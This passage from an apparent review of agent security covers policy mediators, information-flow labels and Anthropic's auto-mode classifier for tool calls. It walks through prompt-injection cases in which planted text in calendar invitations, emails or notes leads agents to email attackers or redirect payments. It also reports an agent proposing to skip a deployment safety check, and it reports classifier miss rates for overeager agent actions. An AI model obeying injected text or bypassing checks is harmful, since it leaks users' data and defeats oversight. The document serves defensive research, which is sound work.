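Progent applies this change automatically because the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed. If a malicious invitation had instead fooled the model into adding a rule that allows emails to an outside address, the solver would find a call that only the new policy allows, and the change would need approval. The operator chooses in advance whether to refuse all such expansions, send them to a person or accept them all.

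With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Shi and colleagues cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and report that the agent kept its ability to complete tasks. The first policy, without any revisions, lowered the rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of the revisions needed approval.

In the main test, Progent accepted every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check never stopped anything. That makes the 1.0% more impressive in one way, but the result depends on GPT-4o not proposing harmful rules when it read the attackers' text. Progent's guarantee would matter most in cases where GPT-4o did propose such rules.

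*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) develops and checks its rules before deployment. A language model drafts them from the tools' specifications, records of harmless tasks, and attacks that got through earlier drafts. An SMT solver then searches for any combination of facts under which the rules would break a safety requirement, and each one it finds leads to another draft. An administrator confirms the final set. Some rules apply to every task, such as a ban on outbound actions that come from injected content. Others require an extra step in certain cases, such as when the origin of an argument is uncertain.

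For each request, ActGov also derives the tools and resources the task needs and blocks all others. It reduces each call to a fixed list of facts, and code applies the rules to those facts. Some facts come directly from the call or the history. For others, such as whether an address came from an untrusted source, a language model picks from a short list of answers. The model never decides whether the call may run, but a wrong answer from it can still lead to a wrong verdict.

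### A second model for the flagged calls only

A policy written in advance will sometimes omit a tool that the task turns out to need. To allow for this, Shavit (2026) gives doubtful calls a second review in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*.

A model first turns the request into an intent graph, in which each node is a goal with the tools allowed for it and any limits on their arguments. An arrow from one goal to another means the first must come before the second. The taxi request would have three goals, with an arrow from the calendar to the taxi. The model may restrict an argument only if the request itself settles the allowed values, such as the manager's address. Ordinary code then compares each call with the graph, which takes a median of 5.7 microseconds.

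In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event and what their email addresses are. The graph contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a hidden instruction to email an attacker, and the undefended agent obeyed it in the logged run. The mediator would have blocked `send_email` because no goal in the graph includes it.

Shavit tested each part of the design separately on 76 tasks by replaying recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent from 2024. Without a defence, 45.7% of the attacks succeeded.

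| What the code checks | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Tool names and arguments | 4.3% | 16.2% |
| Tool names, arguments and order | 2.0% | 31.1% |
| Tool names and arguments, except when the agent only reads the user's own data | 4.3% | 8.8% |

The list of tools stops most of the attacks. Checking the order stops a few more but nearly doubles the number of harmless tasks in which a call is blocked, since an agent often has good reasons to do things in a different order. The last row is the best compromise, because an agent that reads the wrong email does no harm until it writes or sends something, and the mediator still checks those calls. The mediator must also check web page fetches, because the address can carry data out. When Shavit exempted fetches from the strictest version, attack success rose from 2.0% to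 5.8%.

The code also flags calls whose arguments fall outside the graph's limits, but doesn't block them outright. In the version in the last row, about a quarter of the harmless tasks had at least one flagged or blocked call. These calls go to a second model, GPT-5.2. It receives the request, the graph and the earlier calls but none of the tools' output, so text planted in a document can't reach it directly. An attacker may still get words into a call's arguments, and the model is instructed to treat those as untrusted.

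The second model released 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones, taking about 3.6 seconds per decision. The share of harmless tasks with a flagged call fell from 27.6% to 21.1%. The model could have released more if it had seen the tools' output. Without that output, it can't confirm that 12 Mill Road came from the user's calendar and not from an attacker's email. Provenance labels are suited to that check.

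### Results on AgentDojo

The figures below come from different kinds of test. Shi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues ran live agents. Shavit replayed old runs and assumed that a blocked call ends the attack. Tiffany and colleagues used a harder test. They asked whether the policy would permit any series of calls that achieves the attacker's goal, assuming the attacker completely controlled the agent and could fool every AI check inside the policy.

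| Defence | Agent's model | Attacks that succeed, without → with the defence | Tasks completed with no attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, run by Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, run by Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0.8% | 87.8% → 81.6% |
| Progent, run by Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 3.6% → 0% | 65.3% → 38.8% |
| ActGov | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
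| ActGov | GPT-4o mini | 3.6% → 0% | 65.3% → 61.2% |
| Intent graph (tools and arguments, own data exempt) | GPT-4o | 45.7% → 4.3% | 67.1% → 49–61% (estimate) |
| Sapien | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 100% → 5–7% (worst case) | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 tasks |

In Zhang and colleagues' runs, few attacks worked even without a defence. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, ActGov stopped the 6.1% of attacks that would have succeeded, but the agent also completed 12 percentage points fewer tasks when nobody was attacking. That is a poor trade-off if attacks are rare, unless a successful one would be very damaging. Shavit tried to repeat his test with a live GPT-5.2 agent but stopped after a pilot, because the undefended agent didn't follow the injected instruction in any of 20 runs. He describes his results as evidence about older agents that are easier to attack.

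Sapien's worst-case test avoids this difficulty because its results don't depend on how easily the agent is fooled. In the same test, a plain list of permitted tools, also generated for each request, blocked 83–87% of attacks, while Sapien blocked 93–95%. The gap widened on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools, where the researchers wrote attacks that misuse the tools the task needs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the list blocked 32% of those attacks and Sapien blocked 65%.

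About four-fifths of the attacks that Sapien would let through depend on the meaning of content. Usually the agent makes a permitted call with harmful content, such as the text of a message, and no simple test can tell good content from bad. A policy can ask a language model a narrow yes/no question about the text, but the worst-case test counts every such answer as a yes. One of the attack goals on AgentDojo only requires the agent to write a certain sentence in its final answer. This goal accounts for 36% of the successful attacks there, and no system that only checks tool calls could stop it, because it involves no call.

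Sapien is also slow to start. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model. The average task took 66 to 144 seconds in all, compared with 12 to 62 without a policy. On Toolathlon, where tasks run for about nine minutes anyway, Sapien added about two minutes.

### Are generated policies just guesses?

If a language model writes the rules, the mediator may only be enforcing one model's guess about what another model should do. The researchers' own error records show that this is a serious problem.

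Some of the mistakes are mundane. One of Sapien's policies required a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, while the booking system listed "London Luxury". Another blocked an update to a rent payment because the user had called it a standing order and the bank's data recorded it as a single payment. In a third case, the model misspelt an argument's name, so the real argument had no limit. Agents recovered from some of these errors, but of the 20 AgentDojo tasks that included a denied call across the four models, 11 failed.

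Shavit found that the intent graph included every tool the agent needed in 85% of harmless runs, so at least 15% of harmless tasks would hit a block even if everything else worked. In the graphs, 61% of goals had no limits on arguments, because the request didn't determine what those limits should be.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the quality of the rules depended heavily on which model wrote them. Three models each wrote a set of rules without human help for AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the user's task often requires following legitimate instructions from other people. The same DeepSeek-v4-pro agent completed 53% of tasks under the best set and 28% and 32% under the other two. Attacks succeeded in less than 1% of cases under each set.

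Here too, when a generated policy is wrong, it usually blocks something it should allow. On AgentDojo, only 1.8% of the attacks that Sapien would let through trace back to a policy that the model could have made tighter in Sapien's language, although the share was 16% on Toolathlon. So on these benchmarks, the model's mistakes do block legitimate work, as the objection says, but they explain only a minority of the attacks that get through. Tiffany and colleagues add that turning a request into a policy is a narrower job than carrying it out, because the model takes fewer steps where it could go wrong and reads no hostile text.

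A more expressive language can also reduce the guessing. On a task involving an emailed to-do list, the model that wrote the plain list of allowed tools left out `send_email` because the user hadn't asked for any emails and the tool could leak data. The task failed when one item required a reply. Sapien could postpone the decision about `send_email`, and its later policy allowed a reply only to the sender.

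Written rules still handle unfamiliar tasks poorly. With ActGov's rules for AgentDyn, the DeepSeek agent completed 60% of tasks, compared with 77% without a defence. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the rules they had developed on AgentDojo, the agent completed 10%. No attacks succeeded, but an operator probably wouldn't keep using a mediator that let the agent complete so few tasks. With Progent, which writes a new policy for each request, the same agent completed 22% of AgentDyn tasks. Deriving rules from the request therefore doesn't solve the problem either when the agent has to discover most of the work as it goes.

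Vague requests make Sapien too permissive, because it allows every reading of them. "Handle my inbox" justifies almost any email action, and "reply to Bob" fits either sender if two people called Bob have written. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could notice the ambiguity and ask the user first.

### What a proof adds

Operators can go a step further and prove that the mediator applies its rules correctly. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, write policies in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about the code. A call runs only under this condition:

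allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no error occurred)

LeanGuard treats missing data as an error and denies the call. Otherwise, a carelessly written program could treat the rule "the order has not shipped" as satisfied when the order's status is missing, because there is no record of shipping. Rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring that the agent has looked up an order before changing it.

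Sankar and colleagues gave the policy language a separate mathematical definition and proved that the program's decision agrees with it for every possible history of calls. Lean checks the proofs once, when the operator builds the policy, so they add no delay to individual calls. The proof rules out bugs in which the rules are right but the program misapplies them, a guarantee that no other system in this section offers.

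Even a correct program can make a wrong decision if its facts are wrong, so LeanGuard takes them from the company's database, not from the agent. In one retail example, an attacker injects a note claiming that the customer has approved an exchange and directing the agent to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. The agent accepts the note and proposes the call. LeanGuard finds no confirmation from the customer and no such card on the account, so it denies the call and tells the agent which rules failed, with a hint. The agent then asks the customer and submits a valid call.

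Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 278 customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, using five Qwen models. Agents carried out at least 33 calls forbidden by the policy without a guard, and none with LeanGuard. The researchers acknowledge that the latter result follows from the design, so the effect on task completion is more informative. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 70.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When LeanGuard refused calls without giving a reason, completion fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop.

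Lean can also search for a similar call that the policy allows and prove that it is allowed. In a replay of past denials, it found one for 88 of the 252 calls that had failed because of a wrong value. The replacement call typically sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The search took about two milliseconds, but LeanGuard doesn't yet use this search while an agent is running.

None of these proofs show that the rules themselves are sensible. A language model drafted the τ²-bench rules from the benchmark's written policies and people corrected them, and Sankar and colleagues state that the proofs would not catch an error or omission at that stage. In their tests on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In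 half of the lost tasks, the policy blocked the agent from registering a patient, which had to happen before the rest of the medical work. Most of the others required changing something, which the policy in this test did not allow. In telecom, where few tasks require changes, the agents completed as many tasks as before.

The proofs remained valid throughout because LeanGuard did what its rules required. For the taxi request, a proof could show that the agent never emails anyone except the manager. The email about chemotherapy would still pass, because it goes to the manager and the rule doesn't restrict what the body says.

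## How can a decision take account of where data came from and where it is going?

To stop the chemotherapy email, the mediator needs a record that the words in the body came from the user's calendar and that the user hasn't chosen to share them with the manager. It has to make this record when the data arrive and keep it attached while the agent copies, summarises and combines the data.

### Two harmless tools and one leak

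*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a leak in which every part is harmless on its own. One tool queries a database, and another updates project items on GitHub, a site where teams share code and plans. ToolGuardian, a mediator that also inspects tools before admitting them, would reject a tool that both reads database records and contacts outside services. It admits these two because neither does both. The task also permits both the query and the update, so an agent can run the query and then copy the records into a GitHub project item, which sends them to an outside service.

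ToolGuardian blocks this sequence with a rule about earlier calls, much like a ban on external email after the agent has opened a medical record. A task can have an explicit exception to the rule. Ravindran and Deochake tested the full policy on 12 single calls and eight longer workflows, and it decided all 20 correctly. When they removed the rules about combinations from a hand-coded version, it still decided all 12 single calls correctly but allowed four harmful workflows. They wrote the scenarios and the rules together, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the rules do what they intended.

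The rule doesn't check whether the update contains any of the records, so it would also block an agent that had read the database and then marked a project item as "done". To tell a harmless update from one that contains records, the mediator has to track where the data goes after the agent reads it.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

The usual technique for following data is information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. The mediator attaches a provenance label to each piece of data as it enters the system, and computes a new label for anything the agent makes from it. Each label has a confidentiality part, which lists who may read the data, and an integrity part, which records whether someone untrusted could have written or altered it.

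Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how the labels combine. When the agent merges data x with data y, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two. For integrity, the whole is untrusted if any part is. Both rules are cautious, and combining data can make a label more restrictive but never less.

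When a call reaches the mediator, there are two tests. The confidentiality test applies to any call that sends data somewhere:

allow only if recipients ⊆ readers(data)

The integrity test applies to calls with serious effects, such as payments or deletions. The mediator allows such a call only if the agent's decision to make it and the call's arguments are based solely on trusted data. An operator can loosen this rule for particular arguments. For example, Costa and colleagues suggest that when an agent sends a message, the decision to send it and the choice of recipient should be based on trusted data, but the text may come from an untrusted source such as a web search.

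Each test misses some calls that the other would block. If an attacker tricks the agent into emailing a colleague, the confidentiality test alone allows the email as long as the colleague may read the contents. That test limits the damage from an injection but doesn't prevent one. The integrity test alone lets the agent send private data anywhere, provided that nothing untrusted influenced the call.

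### The taxi request with labels

Suppose the operator labels Thursday's calendar entry as readable only by the user, and as untrusted because strangers can send invitations. The user's request is trusted, and anyone may read it. An ordinary agent reads the entry and then writes its remaining tool calls.

Nobody can tell exactly which words in a language model's input affected its output. Costa and colleagues therefore cautiously assume that everything the model has read affected the output, so every call the agent writes after reading the entry has the entry's label.

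| Call | Data it sends | Who may read the data | Destination | Confidentiality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_calendar` | Thursday's date | Anyone | The user's own calendar | Pass |
| `book_taxi` | 12 Mill Road | The user | Taxi firm | Fail |
| `send_email` | "I'll be out on Thursday afternoon for chemotherapy…" | The user | Manager | Fail |
| `send_email` | "I'll be out on Thursday afternoon" | The user | Manager | Fail |

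The mediator finally blocks the indiscreet email, but it also blocks the discreet email and the taxi, so the user gets neither of the things they asked for.

The taxi needs an exception because the driver has to know the address. Somebody with authority over the data must relax its label, which security researchers call declassification. The operator could, for example, let a taxi firm receive an appointment's location when the user has asked for a ride there. The operator could also accept an untrusted address for this one argument, since a false address would usually cause only a wasted trip.

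The user's request already contains everything the manager needs to know, so the model can write the email without having read the entry. The email then needs no exception. CaMeL and Fides, both from 2025, make this possible in different ways.

### CaMeL plans before anything is read

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how Google DeepMind's CaMeL works and how it improves on a design he proposed in 2023. In both designs, a privileged language model plans the work and never sees outside data, while a quarantined language model reads outside data but cannot call tools.

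In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the taxi request, the plan might look like this:

```
entry = read_calendar("2026-10-15")
trip = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the street address and start time", entry,
    output_schema=Trip)
book_taxi(to=trip.address, arrive_by=trip.time)
send_email(to="manager@example.com",
           body="I'll be out on Thursday afternoon.")
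```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the plan line by line.

1. It calls the calendar and stores the reply as `entry`, with tags that record its source and who may read it.
2. It gives `entry` to the quarantined model, which returns an address and a time. The interpreter stores these as `trip` and copies the tags over, because `trip` comes from `entry`.
3. Before it books the taxi, it runs a policy, a small Python function that receives the tool, the arguments and their tags and returns a decision with a reason. Here the policy would contain the operator's exception for taxi firms.
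4. Before it sends the email, it runs the policy for that tool. The body comes from the plan and has no calendar tag, so the email can go out.

The privileged model can't mention chemotherapy, because the word never appears in its input. If the user had asked the agent to tell the manager the reason for the absence, the plan would have to put text from the quarantined model in the message body. That text would keep the calendar's tags, so the policy could block the message or require the user's approval.

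Suppose an invitation contains the hidden line about forwarding the user's emails. Only the quarantined model reads it, and the plan has no step that forwards anything. But the attacker can still corrupt the data, for instance by getting the quarantined model to return a false address. Willison's 2023 design had no defence against this. In an example from the CaMeL paper, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address, and the plan will send the document to the new one. CaMeL's tags deal with this weakness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar email example and shows that an address extracted from untrusted text stays untrusted when it reaches the recipient field, where a policy can test it.

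The arrangement can also hide data from the company that runs the planning model. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own machine could do it. The company would then receive only the user's request.

DeepMind's researchers claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to systems of several agents, describes CaMeL as substantially more secure on that benchmark than three simpler defences, including the tool filter, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL took significantly longer on AgentDojo than defences based on prompts or filters, because it writes whole programs where other agents write single calls.

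Writing the policies is a larger burden. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to specify and maintain them, and that users may tire of approving the calls that the policies don't settle. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through.

### Checking the whole plan in advance

Because CaMeL's plan exists before any tool runs, a mediator can also examine it as a whole. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the plan into a set of states and uses a model checker, a program that explores every path through them. A policy can require that the agent never messages an untrusted recipient on any path, or that something eventually happens. For the taxi request, an operator could require that every path ends with the manager informed, which a policy applied to one call at a time can't express.

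Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects the problem only when it reaches the disconnection, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT finds the offending path before the plan runs, describes it in plain language and sends the description to the privileged model so it can repair the plan. CaMeLoT treats loops as if they might run any number of times, so it can reject some safe plans. CaMeL's checks still take place during the run, because some facts, such as the actual address, are unknown until then.

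### Fides hides data from an ordinary agent

CaMeL's plan cannot change in response to what the tools return. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this restriction with Fides. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built Fides around the ordinary agent loop, so the model still chooses each call after seeing the previous result. When a result has a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, Fides stores it in memory and shows the model only a name for it, such as `#read_calendar_0`.

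The planning model can pass that name to another tool, and Fides fills in the real data with its label just before the mediator checks the call. The planning model can also have a quarantined model extract something from the data. The answer goes into a new variable, whose contents the planning model can't see either. In the taxi request, it would extract the address this way, pass the result to `book_taxi` and write the email without having read the entry.

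Sometimes the planning model needs to see the data to decide what to do next. It can then open the variable, but the conversation takes on the variable's label, and the mediator restricts later calls accordingly. If the model opened the calendar entry, it could no longer email the manager.

Fides offers a compromise for such cases. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers only yes or no, and the planning model reads that answer. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can hardly put an instruction in a single yes or no, so a policy may let the agent continue. The quarantined model then extracts the meeting's details, which go to the calendar tool while staying hidden from the planning model.

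### What Fides cost on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested each part of the design with GPT-4o. The last five columns show the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, first for each of the four settings and then as a simple average.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 | 84 |
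| Labels and policies, nothing hidden | 0 | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 | 42 |
| Fides, policies off | 21 | 64 | 50 | 65 | 64 | 61 |
| Fides, policies on | 0 | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 | 50 |

The policies stopped every attack, with or without hidden data. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks on the full system, but Costa and colleagues inspected the runs by hand and excluded them. They discounted cases such as those where the benchmark recorded a success even though the policy had blocked the tool.

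The zeros depend on correct labels. To get a clear baseline, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An operator doesn't know in advance where attackers will plant text, and a field wrongly marked as trusted would let their attacks through. The result is good evidence that enforcement works when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often they would be right in practice.

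Hiding data let the agent complete some tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked, but the full system still completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. More than two-thirds of that loss occurred with no policy switched on. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, Fides completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%.

A better model can't recover all of the loss. In over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the next step depends on what the agent finds, and many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions. Once the agent reads the file, the policy blocks the payment, which is right if an attacker wrote the file but wrong if the user did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this conflict as an open problem, since agents may have good reason to follow outside documents.

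The evidence for both systems needs some caution. Wang and colleagues classify CaMeL as peer-reviewed but Fides as an unrefereed preprint.

### A reference in place of the private text

*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar idea into a modified version of Android. Before private text reaches the agent, the system replaces it with a placeholder that gives its type and a random identifier, and keeps the real value in a vault. The agent might learn that there is a home address or a payment card, for example, but not see the actual address or card details.

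To use the value, the agent sends a request with the placeholder to a trusted program. The program checks the policy, asks the user if necessary and carries out the request itself. It can type an address directly into an app's form, or compare two private values and return the result. If the result is also private, the agent gets another placeholder. The system tracks values as it copies and combines them, and checks them again before they leave the phone.

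For the taxi request, the agent would receive separate placeholders for the address and the treatment. It would put the address placeholder into the booking and have no reason to use the other. When AOHP needs the user's consent, it can show which data would go where and why, which is more useful than asking whether an app may "access the calendar".

Zhao and colleagues tested the protection with a payment app they had built and annotated for the purpose. It passed all five checks, including hiding card numbers from the agent and asking for consent before a transfer. Private data is easier to protect when the developer has marked the private fields, as in this app. For other apps, AOHP relies on detection rules, which could miss a diagnosis in the title of a calendar entry. In a separate test, the agent completed more tasks with AOHP than with ordinary Android, but AOHP also gave it better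 interfaces, so the comparison doesn't show how much the placeholders hindered the agent.

### Labels that spread

Labels can only become more restrictive unless somebody relaxes them, so an agent that reads one private document early in a long session may then be unable to send anything to anyone. Researchers call this label creep. A March 2026 survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, warns that it can make agents unusable unless there are safe, automatic ways to declassify data.

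Dividing the work among several agents helps, because an agent that hasn't seen the private data keeps a clean label. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by simulating tasks of 20 calls, without running a language model. They counted a call as restricted if it introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. When a task had four sensitive calls and five agents passed all their messages through a central agent, about 5 percentage points more of the calls were restricted than when the agents sent data directly to whichever agent needed it.

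Dividing the work among more agents also reduced the share of restricted calls, and so did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents. But more agents can mean many more connections to monitor, and no arrangement stopped the spread entirely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that declassification is also necessary.

*APPA* (2026) isolates the private data for a shorter time. The agent starts a temporary copy of itself, which inherits the conversation, reads the private data and takes on the restrictive label. The copy then returns a result in a fixed format and shuts down, leaving the original agent's label unchanged. In tests, agents completed 64% to 91% of their work, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) goes further than the two-model designs by letting a sub-agent keep calling tools after reading untrusted data, as long as the labels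 permit each call.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected an output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels this way for an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but it missed a real flow in 3.9% of runs. The method therefore gives up certainty, which is the main reason to use labels. That error rate may be acceptable for ordinary office documents, but a medical record that loses its label by mistake can be sent anywhere.

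### Labels that are too coarse

The calendar entry contains an address that the taxi firm needs and a diagnosis that it doesn't. If the whole entry has one label, the operator has to release both or neither. Fides can label each field separately, which works if the calendar stores the location apart from the title. But the example entry is a single line of text, and people can type anything into such fields. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, it is still unresolved which pieces of data should get their own labels, because a language model's input is one stream that may mix several sources.

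Fides also records the type of an extracted value, but only as a measure of how much information it can hold. An email address and a diagnosis are both strings of text, so they get the same type. AOHP's placeholders distinguish an address from a diagnosis if the system recognises each one. CaMeL can request only an address from the quarantined model, but a mistaken or manipulated model might return "Riverside Cancer Hospital, oncology entrance, 12 Mill Road", and the policy would need a format check to detect this.

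Even dividing data perfectly into fields can't settle every case. A cancer hospital's street address reveals something about the user's health to a taxi firm, but the firm needs the address. "I have a hospital appointment" might be appropriate to share with one manager but not with another. A label records who may read a piece of data, so someone must first decide that for each piece and each recipient.

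### Refusals and choices that give something away

If a planted instruction makes the agent try to open the user's cancer records, the refusal can reveal that such records exist, and the agent can then put that fact in an email that contains no labelled data. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) handles this with a mediator, ARM, that keeps a graph of calls and the data that passed between them. When ARM refuses a call, it adds the refusal to the graph and links it to the agent's next call. The link lets ARM block that call if it would send something out.

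In a small test, ARM blocked all three attacks, while a simpler system that tracked only returned data missed them all. One attack relied on a refusal, and the other two used data that had passed through several steps or came from mixed sources. ARM's link between a refusal and a later action is a guess based on timing, since nobody can see whether the refusal influenced the model. ARM may therefore block a harmless email just because it follows a refusal.

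Giving less information in the refusal also helps. The checker in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) returns only the word SAFE or BLOCKED. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that, in a CaMeL-style agent, an attacker who can see the arguments of a refused call can learn about private notes, whereas showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

Private data can also affect whether the agent makes a call. Suppose an agent's plan is to email the manager only if the calendar entry mentions a hospital. The email might say just "I'll be out on Thursday", but a manager who knew about the plan could infer that the entry mentions a hospital. Fides doesn't prevent this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues argue that doing so would mean banning almost every outgoing call after a private read, which few users would accept.

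In the LeanGuard tests, agents completed slightly fewer tasks when the mediator gave no reason for a denial. An operator could explain a refusal when the problem is in the agent's own arguments, such as a wrong recipient, but give the same unexplained refusal whether a record is protected or doesn't exist.

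## Can a second AI model judge whether a call matches what the user asked?

A label can stop the email about chemotherapy only if somebody has already decided that the manager may not read the diagnosis. A language model doesn't need that decision, because it can compare the email with the user's request. The user asked to let the manager know about Thursday afternoon and gave no reason, so the mention of chemotherapy goes beyond the request. But nobody can be sure in advance what the model will decide, and it can misread a request just as the agent can.

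The best-documented mediator of this kind is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A second model, called the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). In August, it announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

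### Which calls reach the classifier

Anthropic sorts calls into three tiers, and only the third goes to the classifier:

- Tier 1 covers tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with calls that the user has chosen always to allow.
- Tier 2 covers edits to files inside the project's folder. The harness lets these through to avoid delay, and because version control lets the user review them later.
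- Tier 3 covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new sub-agents and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

Many users had told Claude Code to allow every command that starts with `python`, which saves clicks but lets the agent run almost any program. Auto mode suspends such broad rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic accepts that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

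Operators can also forbid an action outright. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, ordinary software enforces these rules before the classifier runs, and the classifier cannot override them.

### How the classifier reaches a verdict

Suppose a user asks the agent to deploy a new version of a website. The deployment fails a safety check, and the agent proposes the same command with a flag that skips the check. Anthropic's incident log contains a similar case. The proposed call is a shell command, so it goes to the classifier.

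In stage one, the classifier gives a one-word answer on whether to block the call, and it is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most calls pass this stage and run immediately, but this one probably would not. In stage two, the same model receives the same input, except that the final instruction is now to reason before deciding. It would find a block rule against skipping safeguards on shared infrastructure, look for an exception, and then consider whether the user had authorised the action. The user asked for a deployment but did not ask to skip the check, so the classifier would deny the call.

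The fixed part of its instructions requires the classifier to judge what an action does, however the agent has worded it. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier has to consider the program. It must also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order.

Users and organisations can change three other parts of the instructions.

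| Part | What it sets | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Which code repositories, storage and web domains count as inside the organisation | Only the repository in use |
| Block rules | What the classifier should stop | More than twenty rules, against actions such as destroying data, weakening security, using credentials the agent came across and bypassing review |
| Exceptions | Harmless actions that a block rule would otherwise catch | A short list, such as installing packages that the project already declares |

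The configuration guide warns that an individual developer's exception can override an organisation's ordinary block rule. By August, Anthropic had added "hard denies" for actions the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. But the classifier still has to recognise such an action, so a hard deny gives less protection than a rule that ordinary software enforces.

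After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed without working around the block, so a wrong denial usually results in only one retry. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the session if it is running unattended and nobody can approve calls.

### What the classifier doesn't read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about its own actions, because the agent might wrongly claim that the user had already approved something. It also removes the tools' results, where an attacker could have planted instructions. If instructions on a web page lead the agent to try to send a password file to an unfamiliar address, the classifier doesn't see the page, but it can still refuse the call because the user didn't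 ask for it.

Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it can't determine whether the agent found a detail in them or made it up. This matters if, for example, the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name. The second model in Shavit's design also works without tool output and has the same limitation.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it also received the agent's prose and the tools' results, it did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because the longer text gave the agent's account more influence. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had clearly requested.

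The agent still reads the tools' results, but a separate detector scans them first and adds a warning if they seem to contain an injection. An attacker therefore has to get past the detector, divert the agent, and get it to propose a call that the classifier rates as both safe and authorised.

Sub-agents need extra checks. The main agent's instructions look like the user's to a sub-agent's classifier, so any task would seem authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it over. When the sub-agent finishes, auto mode also reviews its actions, in case something the sub-agent read diverted it, and adds a warning to the results if the review finds a problem.

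### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic published these results for the two stages:

| Test set | Measure | Stage one alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage two removes nearly all the false blocks, but it also allows some harmful actions that stage one had caught. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from cases where an agent was trying to help and went too far. It is also the least certain figure, since each of the 52 actions changes it by about two percentage points. An employee refused each action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no harmful actions that went unnoticed.

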